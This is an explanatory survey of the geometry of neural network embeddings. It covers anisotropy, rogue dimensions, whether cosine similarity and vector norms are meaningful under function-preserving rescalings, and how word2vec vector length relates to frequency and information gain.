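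The penalty only pulls the average direction of the rows towards zero, so rows split evenly between two opposite directions would satisfy it while lying on a single line. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved that degeneration is likely under certain conditions even with the penalty.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined the vectors inside the network, which depend on the surrounding sentence, rather than the word embedding matrix. It covered ELMo, which uses recurrent networks, and the transformers BERT and GPT-2. For each layer, Ethayarajh used a sample of 1,000 embeddings to estimate the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in different contexts. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, and it was generally higher in later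 layers. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to nearly 1 in layer 12.

These averages matter for interpreting any other cosine from the same layer. Suppose the embeddings of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, "dog" has almost the same embedding everywhere. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average for each layer:

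adjusted self-similarity = average cosine between occurrences of one word − average cosine between random words

After this correction, GPT-2's last layer seemed to give each word an almost entirely new embedding in every context.

Language models that always choose the most probable next word tend to produce dull, repetitive text. *Effidit* (2022), which describes a writing assistant, attributes this to anisotropic token embeddings, which lie in a narrow cone. The assistant's developers introduced a training method that spreads the embeddings out and a new rule for choosing words. If repetition falls after both changes, the new rule alone could be the reason.

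### A few coordinates produce most of the cone

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is possible to see where a high average comes from. For vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the contributions add up to the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If the embeddings really filled a narrow cone in all 768 dimensions, many coordinates would contribute similar amounts. In fact one to three coordinates, which they named "rogue dimensions", usually supplied most of the total.

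A single constant coordinate can raise the average cosine similarity substantially. Suppose an embedding has 99 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, plus one coordinate fixed at 20. Its average squared length is 99 + 400 = 499. In the inner product of two such vectors, the fixed coordinate always contributes 400 and the others contribute 0 on average, so the mean cosine is about 400/499, or 0.80. Without the fixed coordinate, it is about 0. The fixed coordinate carries no information about the input and adds nothing to the covariance trace, which is 99 in both cases.

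The example also shows a weakness of subtracting a baseline. If the other 99 coordinates of two typical vectors have cosine c, the full vectors have a cosine of about 0.80 + 0.20c. Two words with c = 0.5 therefore have a full cosine of 0.90, and subtracting 0.80 leaves only 0.10. The subtraction removes the offset but leaves differences in cosine at a fifth of their original size. With a baseline of 0.99 they would shrink to a hundredth, so almost any word would appear to have a new embedding in every context. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most in each layer, occurrences of the same word were consistently similar in all layers of all models.

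A rogue dimension doesn't have to raise the average. If the extra coordinate is +20 for half the inputs and −20 for the other half, the mean cosine is about 0, but nearly every pair has a cosine close to 0.80 or −0.80, and the sign depends on that coordinate alone. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the largest contributors and checked how well the new cosines accounted for the old ones across pairs (r², where 1 means fully):

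| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.99 |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar, while no single coordinate has this effect in Word2Vec.

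The researchers then set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed, over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate the cosine, called rogue dimensions, had almost no effect on the predictions. This could happen, for example, if such a coordinate adds nearly the same amount to every word's score, which would leave the probabilities almost unchanged. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. Many rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first token of the input.

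Timkey and van Schijndel then standardised the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate could dominate because of its scale. They compared cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved the agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was often enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. This contradicts earlier studies, which had concluded that the last layers of these models lose information about word meaning.

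Layer-by-layer curves of other geometric statistics can mislead in a similar way. Many studies have found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of embeddings, the number of independent directions in which the data can vary locally, rises in the early layers and falls later. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as most common layers do. The estimated curves must therefore reflect something other than the true intrinsic dimension.

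### Rival causes

Rare words were the first proposed cause, but *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that Gao and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because the sizes of the embedding updates matter as well as their directions. If the model gives word i probability pᵢ, plain gradient descent changes the correct word's embedding in proportion to (1 − pᵢ)h and every other embedding in proportion to −pᵢh, where h is the model's final hidden vector. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, the updates are proportional to +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which sum to zero. The updates always cancel in this way because the probabilities sum to 1, so the average embedding stays where it began, however rare some words are.

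Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this running average is roughly proportional to a word's frequency. A word 100 times rarer therefore gets steps about 10 times as large for the same gradient. If the third word in the example is rare enough for its step to triple while the others stay the same, the moves become +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.6h. They sum to −0.4h, so the average row moves away from h.

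Coupled Adam, an optimizer built to test this, uses one shared running average for all the words in the vocabulary, so that the updates to their embeddings cancel again. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean embedding from 82 percent of the average embedding length to 3 percent. Training the embeddings with plain gradient descent plus momentum reduced it to 2 percent. The derivation predicts both results, which makes this the best-supported of the proposed causes, at least for the embedding matrix.

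Rare words can't fully explain the high average cosines between vectors inside a network. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* examines models that read characters or bytes, where rare words should matter much less, and finds high average cosines in at least one layer of each. Speech transformers had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer, while most of the convolutional image networks in the study had averages near zero. This suggests that self-attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on the others, may be a cause. It computes two vectors per token, a query and a key, and compares queries with keys by inner products.

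The paper tests this in two ways. Adding the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper, meaning concentrated on fewer tokens, although small additions had little effect. In saved checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention grew sharper. The team argues that the drift occurs because training favours sharp attention, which the drift helps produce. The two changes occurred together in a single training run, but nobody tested whether attention would stay diffuse if the drift were prevented.

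"Inherent" is also too strong, because two of the image transformers in the same study, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines. Machina and Mercer (2024) argue the opposite case in *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying. That fits the Adam account, because without tying the drift affects only the unembedding matrix and not the vectors that enter the first layer. The causes are compatible, since word frequency and Adam together explain a shift in the embedding matrix, and attention may add another in later layers.

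### Whether anisotropy harms performance

Coupled Adam also makes it possible to test directly whether the shift does harm, because it removes most of the shift during training and changes nothing else in the setup. These are the results for the larger models, with one training run per entry. The second column gives the length of the mean embedding as a fraction of the average embedding length, and accuracy is averaged over several language tasks.

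| Parameters and training tokens | Relative mean length, Adam → Coupled | Test loss, Adam → Coupled | Accuracy, Adam → Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 0.402 → 0.396 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 0.451 → 0.441 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 0.446 → 0.447 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 0.490 → 0.492 |

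With the amount of data that makes best use of the computing budget, Coupled Adam made both larger models slightly worse. With four times as much data, it made them slightly better, but by margins that a different random seed could easily reverse. The smaller models, which were trained with three seeds each, provide stronger evidence for Coupled Adam. The 125-million-parameter model's loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. But plain gradient descent spread that model's embeddings even more evenly and gave a loss of 3.00, so the model with the most isotropic embeddings didn't have the lowest loss.

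A further experiment varied the learning rate of the embeddings. The isotropy score that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk use, which is 1 for perfectly even embeddings, ranged from 0.97 down to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Over the same range the relative length of the mean embedding never exceeded 0.06, which corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.004 if the lengths are equal. The same embeddings can therefore be almost completely anisotropic by one standard measure and almost completely isotropic by another. (The isotropy score uses exponentials of inner products, so it depends on the vectors' lengths, which the cosine ignores.)

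In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) evaluated the leading methods for making the embeddings of existing transformers more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. They suggest that the adjustment is unnecessary because earlier work had found the embeddings to be fairly evenly spread within local regions, even where the whole set looks like a cone. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) reached a similar conclusion for text clustering, finding that anisotropy had only a limited effect on how well sentence embeddings formed meaningful groups.

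The harm is much clearer when people use cosine similarity to compare a model's embeddings. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity metrics on 19 text encoders, using seven datasets that label how closely pairs of sentences are related. Parupudi called an encoder "crowded" if a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the total variance. On the ten encoders that were not crowded, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. On the nine crowded encoders, the average gain was 0.055. A metric that compares only the rank order of the coordinates within each vector, so that a very large coordinate counts only as the highest rank, achieved nearly all of that gain.

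GPT-2 was the most crowded encoder, with 41 percent of its variance in one coordinate and a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Some larger models have single coordinates with values in the thousands, known as massive activations. Across all 19 encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain over cosine. The linear correlation for the mean cosine, the statistic that made the cone well known, was only 0.69. Parupudi computed several geometric measures and emphasised the one that predicted best, so 0.95 may be somewhat too high, although the correlation was still 0.91 without GPT-2.

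Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder's embeddings. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and reduced the alternatives' advantage by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10 percent. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions held useful information there. The comparison with random directions is strong evidence that a few dominant directions make cosine a worse measure. They explain only part of the difference between the two groups, though. Removing them closed about a third of the gap to the well-spread encoders, which score 0.602 with cosine, and most of those encoders had been trained specifically to place similar sentences close together.

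Cosine can be more misleading for some words than for others, even within a single layer. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT embeddings with human judgements and found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words, both to other words and to other occurrences of themselves. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of meanings a word has. They conjecture that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space. Subtracting one baseline per layer can't correct an error that depends on the word. The bias may also partly explain Ethayarajh's earlier finding that "the", "of", "to" and similar words, which are among the most frequent in English, have some of the most context-dependent embeddings.

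### Checking for collapsed layers

Mean cosine is more reliable for detecting whether a layer has failed altogether. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, studied two networks that predict the energies of materials and the forces on their atoms. They saved each layer's embeddings for 154,875 crystals and trained separate small models to predict the crystals' properties from them. Density was easiest to predict from early layers, and band gap, which determines whether a material conducts electricity, from later ones. They checked the embeddings and ruled out the possibility that some layers had collapsed, giving nearly the same vector for every crystal, which would have made every property hard to predict from those layers.

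Mean cosine similarity is enough to check the modest claim that a layer doesn't give every input the same vector. If it did, the mean would be 1, so a value well below 1 rules this out. A high value doesn't prove collapse, since GPT-2's last layer has one and still works. The mean can also be low when a layer sends all its inputs to two opposite points, which can be detected from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

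## Changing a network's coordinates without changing its output

A few dominant coordinates can distort the cosines between embeddings, but a more basic problem is that the cosines can change without affecting the network's outputs. In many networks, a researcher could stretch the embeddings at one layer and shrink the next layer's weights to match. This function-preserving transformation can change the embeddings' lengths, angles and covariance trace, so none of these statistics alone can determine the outputs. How serious this objection is depends on which changes a real network permits and how many of them training rules out.

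### A recommender in which every item resembles only itself

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from what all users have consumed. The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with a row for every item and k columns, so that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has consumed, and the predicted score is the inner product of the user's and the item's embeddings. Practitioners often compare items by cosine similarity afterward, although training does not use it.

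Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of a penalty against overfitting:

Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The product penalty depends on A and B only through ABᵀ. Multiplying the first column of A by 10 and dividing the first column of B by 10 leaves ABᵀ, and so the loss, unchanged. Every column can be rescaled this way by its own factor. This stretches the item embeddings by different amounts along different axes, so their cosines change. With separate penalties, the same rescaling makes one penalty larger and the other smaller. Only one choice of scaling minimises their sum, so the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines.

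In the extreme case, where k equals the number of items, one choice of factors makes B an orthogonal matrix, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every item then has a cosine of 0 with every other item, although the model makes the same recommendations as before. In these coordinates, the cosines between a user and the items still rank the items exactly as the model's scores do. Another choice of factors gives quite different item cosines and makes the cosines between users equal to those of the raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about users.

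The team also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained models with k = 50. Three moderate rescalings of one solution gave very different patterns of item similarity. The team judged these patterns by eye and did not measure how well each rescaling recovered the clusters.

Separate penalties remove the ambiguity, but the resulting similarities can still be poor. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones, and note that the product penalty tends to predict new data better. They propose training the model on cosine similarity directly, or taking cosines between the rows of XABᵀ, where the arbitrary factors cancel. They also recommend standardising the data or correcting for item popularity before or during training, because normalising the embeddings afterwards is too late.

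### The same outputs with almost any angle

Two embeddings, (1,1) and (1,−1), are enough to show the effect. Suppose the next layer computes 4x + 2y:

| Change | Embeddings | Next layer | Outputs | Cosine | Mean norm | Population trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1), (1,−1) | 4x + 2y | 6, 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Double x | (2,1), (2,−1) | 2x + 2y | 6, 2 | 0.6 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Triple y | (1,3), (1,−3) | 4x + ⅔y | 6, 2 | −0.8 | 3.16 | 9 |

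Stretching x by a factor s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. (Doubling x doesn't change the trace here because both embeddings have the same x.)

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states the general rule. If a layer with weights W reads an embedding h, then for any invertible matrix D,

h → Dh and W → WD⁻¹

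leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. The covariance matrix Σ becomes DΣDᵀ. If the embeddings vary in every direction, some D turns Σ into any other covariance matrix with the same property. The trace can therefore be any positive number, and the variance can lie almost entirely along one direction or be equal in all of them.

Cain tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and a small convolutional network that classifies photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, Cain transformed the embeddings just before the final linear classifier and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two embeddings changed by an average of 0.133 for Digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

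Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, before and after. The Jaccard index, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.72 in both experiments. Two lists of ten that share m members have a Jaccard index of m/(20 − m), so about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and 16 percent were replaced. The paper concludes that roughly 28 percent changed, which is too high.

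These changes depend on the D that Cain chose. On CIFAR-10, a matrix whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest changed the cosines by 0.08 on average and changed the nearest neighbour of 37 percent of inputs, while a pure rotation changed neither. Algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so the experiments illustrate the problem but don't measure how arbitrary the cosines of an ordinary trained network are.

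### What a ReLU, a readout and a normalisation layer permit

A linear readout can undo any invertible matrix applied to the embeddings, but the network must also be able to produce the transformed embeddings. Many networks compute their embeddings with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotated ReLU outputs usually contain negative numbers, so the network needs an extra linear layer to produce them.

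Later layers can't always undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. The vectors (0,1) and (0,2) pass through a ReLU unchanged. After a quarter turn they are (−1,0) and (−2,0), and the ReLU sets both to (0,0), so every later layer gives the same output for both. Later layers can undo scaling by a positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove that a linear map after a ReLU can undo one before it only if the earlier map reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive factor. They also transformed one layer of trained CIFAR-10 networks, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and positive scaling than after a random rotation.

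A ReLU removes most of Cain's freedom to change coordinates, but it doesn't make cosines reliable. It blocks rotations, which leave all three statistics unchanged, and still permits stretches of single neurons, which change them. Two ReLU embeddings with no active neuron in common have a cosine of 0 however much Cain stretches the neurons, but if they share an active neuron, stretching it enough brings their cosine close to 1.

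Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, can be changed in fewer ways without changing their output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks computing the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. Reordering neurons or flipping their signs doesn't affect lengths, angles or the trace.

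In a transformer, which coordinate changes preserve the output depends on where the vectors come from. The vectors passed from block to block go through a normalisation layer before each block uses them. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Scaling the whole vector therefore doesn't change the result, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) explains. Later weights can undo a rotation, and the compression method in *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on this. But stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square by a different factor for each input, which fixed weights generally can't correct.

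*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) adds that rotations are possible only after merging the gains into neighbouring weights. Reorderings and sign flips are still possible with the gains left in place. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven transformers, and their output scores moved by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't permit this, moved its scores by more than 100.

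| Change to the embeddings | What can absorb it | Trace | Norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the coordinates | Linear readout, ReLU, tanh, RMSNorm | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate | Linear readout, RMSNorm with merged gains | Same | Same | Same |
| Scale everything equally | Linear readout, ReLU, RMSNorm | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Stretch one coordinate | Linear readout, ReLU | Usually changes | Changes | Changes |

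Between the blocks of a transformer, cosine similarity is therefore fairly reliable, and only the overall scale of the norms and trace is arbitrary. Other parts of the model allow more changes of coordinates. An attention head compares queries with keys by inner products, so multiplying all its queries by c and dividing all its keys by c leaves the attention scores unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this rescaling works even with rotary position embeddings, which restrict more general changes.

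Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix adds the same amount to every token's score, and this amount cancels when the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. A large enough shift can therefore push the rows into a narrow cone, with a mean cosine close to 1, without changing any probability. This fits the finding that Coupled Adam could remove most of the shift with little effect on the loss. In a model with weight tying, the shift also changes the input embeddings, so it can change the output.

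### Training rules out most coordinate systems

The main reply is that training is more likely to produce some of the networks that compute the same function than others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, because it learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, but stretching them does.

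The lengths of embeddings and the angles between them can affect what a network learns next, even where they have no separate effect on what it computes now. If a linear readout computes w·h from an embedding h, and its error is e, a step of gradient descent changes w by −ηeh, where η is the step size. The output for another input with embedding h′ then changes by −ηe(h·h′). Doubling every embedding and halving w keeps the current outputs the same but makes this change four times as large.

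There is also evidence that separately trained networks end up with similar geometry. Kornblith and colleagues found similar main directions of variation in networks that started from different random weights. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured what share of the variation between images in a single coordinate would reappear after retraining an image classifier with a new seed. The share was 0.003 for the raw coordinates, so the tenth coordinate of one network was almost unrelated to the tenth of another. After they fitted a rotation between networks on half the test images, the share on the other half was 0.813. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so these must already have been largely alike.

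Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, is one reason for such agreement. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have length 1 and its outgoing weights have length 4, the penalty is 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged but lowers the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8. *PathProx* (2022) proves that the two lengths are equal at the minimum, which fixes each neuron's scaling. Even very weak weight decay is enough in principle. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as the penalty's strength shrinks to zero, the best solutions approach the smallest weights that give an optimal function.

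Reproducible coordinates still depend on the training method. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. It approximates the effect of the randomness by adding a penalty on the size of the gradients. Almost all the best solutions of the ordinary loss have different representations, but those that also minimise the penalty share one, up to rotation and scale. The penalty balances the gradients of neighbouring layers, whereas weight decay balances their weights, and the two often conflict. Two laboratories using different training methods could therefore train networks with the same outputs and each get repeatable cosines that disagree with the other's.

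*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) is a reply to Steck and colleagues. Bouhsine accepts their result but blames the practice of training on inner products and then measuring angles. Bouhsine argues that if training keeps every item embedding at length 1, no stretch is possible because it would change some of the lengths.

The proof fails when stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged but alters the cosine between them. Rescaled to length 1, the example vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying x by √1.5 and y by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. Such cases become rarer as the number of items grows. Ruling them out for every invertible matrix takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items, which is 1,275 for k = 50, slightly more than Steck and colleagues simulated. Bouhsine's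 conclusion should therefore hold for a large catalogue. It is even more likely to hold for models such as SimCLR, an image model whose training loss, as You notes, is computed from cosines between embeddings.

### When noise ties the representation to the task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much the representation can vary in a two-layer linear network, which computes h = W₁x and then the output W₂h. They describe every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible, and compare the resulting tables of inner products between embeddings, which determine all the embeddings' lengths and cosines.

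If the only requirement is the best fit, the table can be almost anything. One example arranges the embeddings of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still places each item correctly in a hierarchy. Requiring the overall map W₂W₁ to be as small as possible doesn't make the table unique, because it constrains only the product. Either of two stricter requirements does: minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² or minimising ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X now holds the training inputs. The first is ordinary weight decay. The second penalises the embeddings and the readout weights, as the separate penalties do in the recommender.

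Braun and colleagues then asked what practical advantage would lead a network to such a solution. Good performance on new data doesn't require one. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs, since input noise passes through W₂W₁ as a whole and its average cost depends only on that product. Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the embedding, so it does more harm when embeddings are long, and an error in W₁ passes through W₂, so it does more harm when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to

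‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and must turn an input of 1 into an output of 6. Weights of 1 and 6 give a cost of 37, weights of 2 and 3 give 13, and two weights of √6 give the minimum, 12. All three networks compute the same function, but the last is the least sensitive to errors in its weights.

Embedding length matters here because ‖W₁X‖² is the number of inputs times the average squared norm of the embeddings. But short embeddings aren't better in themselves, since the network with weights 1 and 6 has the shortest embedding of the three and the highest cost.

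Nonlinear networks have no comparable complete description, so the team tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They stretched neurons, duplicated them, or added neurons with no outgoing weights, without changing the outputs. Noise in the weights then raised the error faster than in the original networks, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Neurons with no outgoing weights can raise the trace and even the number of directions in use while contributing nothing to the output, which is a problem for any statistic of the whole layer.

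### Invariant quantities and whitening

For a layer of fixed width, every invertible linear change of coordinates preserves each output score, the number of independent directions the embeddings occupy, and whether a linear classifier could separate two groups of inputs. The trace, the mean norm and the mean cosine can change. A researcher who wants to use these three can either show that the architecture permits only coordinate changes that preserve them, or choose a coordinate system and state which one.

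Cain makes such a choice by whitening the embeddings with D = Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1, and calls the result a "canonical" coordinate system. Whitening removes the ambiguity in the cosines, because if two sets of embeddings of the same inputs differ by an invertible matrix, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged. But the covariance trace of whitened embeddings always equals the number of dimensions, whatever the network has learned, so whitening makes the trace useless.

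Whitening also changes how much each direction contributes to cosine similarity. In the Digits network, the variances along the main directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest. If the low-variance directions are mostly noise, the cosines computed after whitening will be too. Kornblith and colleagues argue against making comparisons unaffected by every invertible change of coordinates, because the variance along a direction is consistent between networks and useful for tasks.

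They also prove that a comparison with this invariance can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. For example, if all the embeddings are linearly independent, whitening them without subtracting the mean makes every pair exactly orthogonal. This is what happens in the recommender where each item resembles only itself, because the orthogonal matrix B is a whitened set of item embeddings.

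When there are more inputs than dimensions, the whitened cosines carry information, but they depend on the inputs used to estimate Σ. For the same network and pair of sentences, estimating Σ from news articles would generally give a different cosine than estimating it from computer code. Cosines also differ under other conventions, such as the causal inner product for language models, which is based on the unembedding matrix.

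## Vector length as a measure of information and importance

Rescaling can lengthen an embedding without changing the network's output, so a long vector isn't necessarily important. Still, distinctive words often have longer vectors than common, uninformative ones. For one widely used kind of word vector, this pattern follows from how the vectors are trained.

### Word frequency and distinctive contexts

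Word2vec trains a small network on which words appear near each other, and gives every word one vector. Its users disagreed about whether a vector's length reflects only how often a word occurs, or also how similar its contexts are. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 theoretical physics papers.

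The names of the months provided a test because they appear in these abstracts mostly in the dates of conferences and summer schools. When contexts were similar, length rose with frequency. "October" occurred 11 times and had a vector of length 3.83, while "June" occurred 73 times and had a vector of length 5.95. But "may", which is usually a verb, occurred 2,229 times and had the shortest vector of the twelve, at 2.23. Schakel and Wilson's explanation is that each context pulls a vector in its own direction during training, and pulls in different directions partly cancel. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) each have a length of 1, but their average has a length of 0.71.

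Across the whole vocabulary, vector length rose with word frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. "The" occurred 257,866 times and had a length of 1.49. In natural text, frequent words also tend to appear in more varied contexts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of frequency on length from that of context variety.

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated the effects of word frequency and context by editing the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia. In one experiment, they replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several invented words, chosen at random so that the first replaced about half the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. The invented words had the same contexts but different frequencies, and the more frequent ones got longer vectors. In the other experiment, the invented words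 were equally frequent, but a growing share of their occurrences were at random places in the text. Their vectors shortened roughly in proportion to that share.

These experiments change the training data, so they show that frequency and context each affect vector length, at least in the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. A meaningless word scattered at random through the text had a vector of length 2.5, so the origin isn't the natural zero point.

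### Squared length and information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, derived what length measures in the other main version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling. The information gain of a word w is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of its neighbours and the overall distribution of words:

KL(w) = Σ p(c | w) · log [p(c | w) / p(c)], summed over all words c

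Here p(c | w) is the probability that a neighbour of w is the word c, and p(c) is the overall frequency of c. "The" has an information gain of 0.04, because its neighbours are close to a random sample of the text. "Stenella", a genus of dolphins, has an information gain of 10.24.

Skip-gram gives each word a word vector u and a second vector v for its role as a neighbour. Training teaches the model to distinguish real neighbours from words drawn at random from a distribution q. If it does this perfectly, then

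p(c | w) = ν · q(c) · exp(u_w · v_c)

where ν is the number of random words per real neighbour. This is a member of an exponential family, a well-studied class of distributions that here has the form

p(c | u) = q(c) · exp(u · v_c − ψ(u))

where ψ(u) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose some vector u₀ gives the overall distribution p(c). A word with u_w = u₀ has an information gain of zero. KL divergence is never negative, so this is a minimum, where the slope is zero too. Close to the minimum, the quadratic term is therefore the largest. Its coefficients come from the second derivatives of ψ, which in an exponential family equal the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, G:

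2 · KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

Training doesn't produce u₀, so Oyama and colleagues use the frequency-weighted mean of the word vectors instead. Multiplying the centred vector by G^(1/2) makes the right-hand side an ordinary squared length.

The result therefore concerns a vector's length after centring and stretching. A function-preserving transformation can change the raw length but not the centred and stretched length, because G changes to compensate.

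In a toy example, the approximation is close for a short vector but much too large for a longer one. Suppose two equally common neighbours have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and −1, so that u₀ = 0 and G = 1. For a word at u = 0.5, the information gain is 0.111 and the approximation gives 0.125. At u = 2, the information gain is 0.60 and the approximation gives 2.

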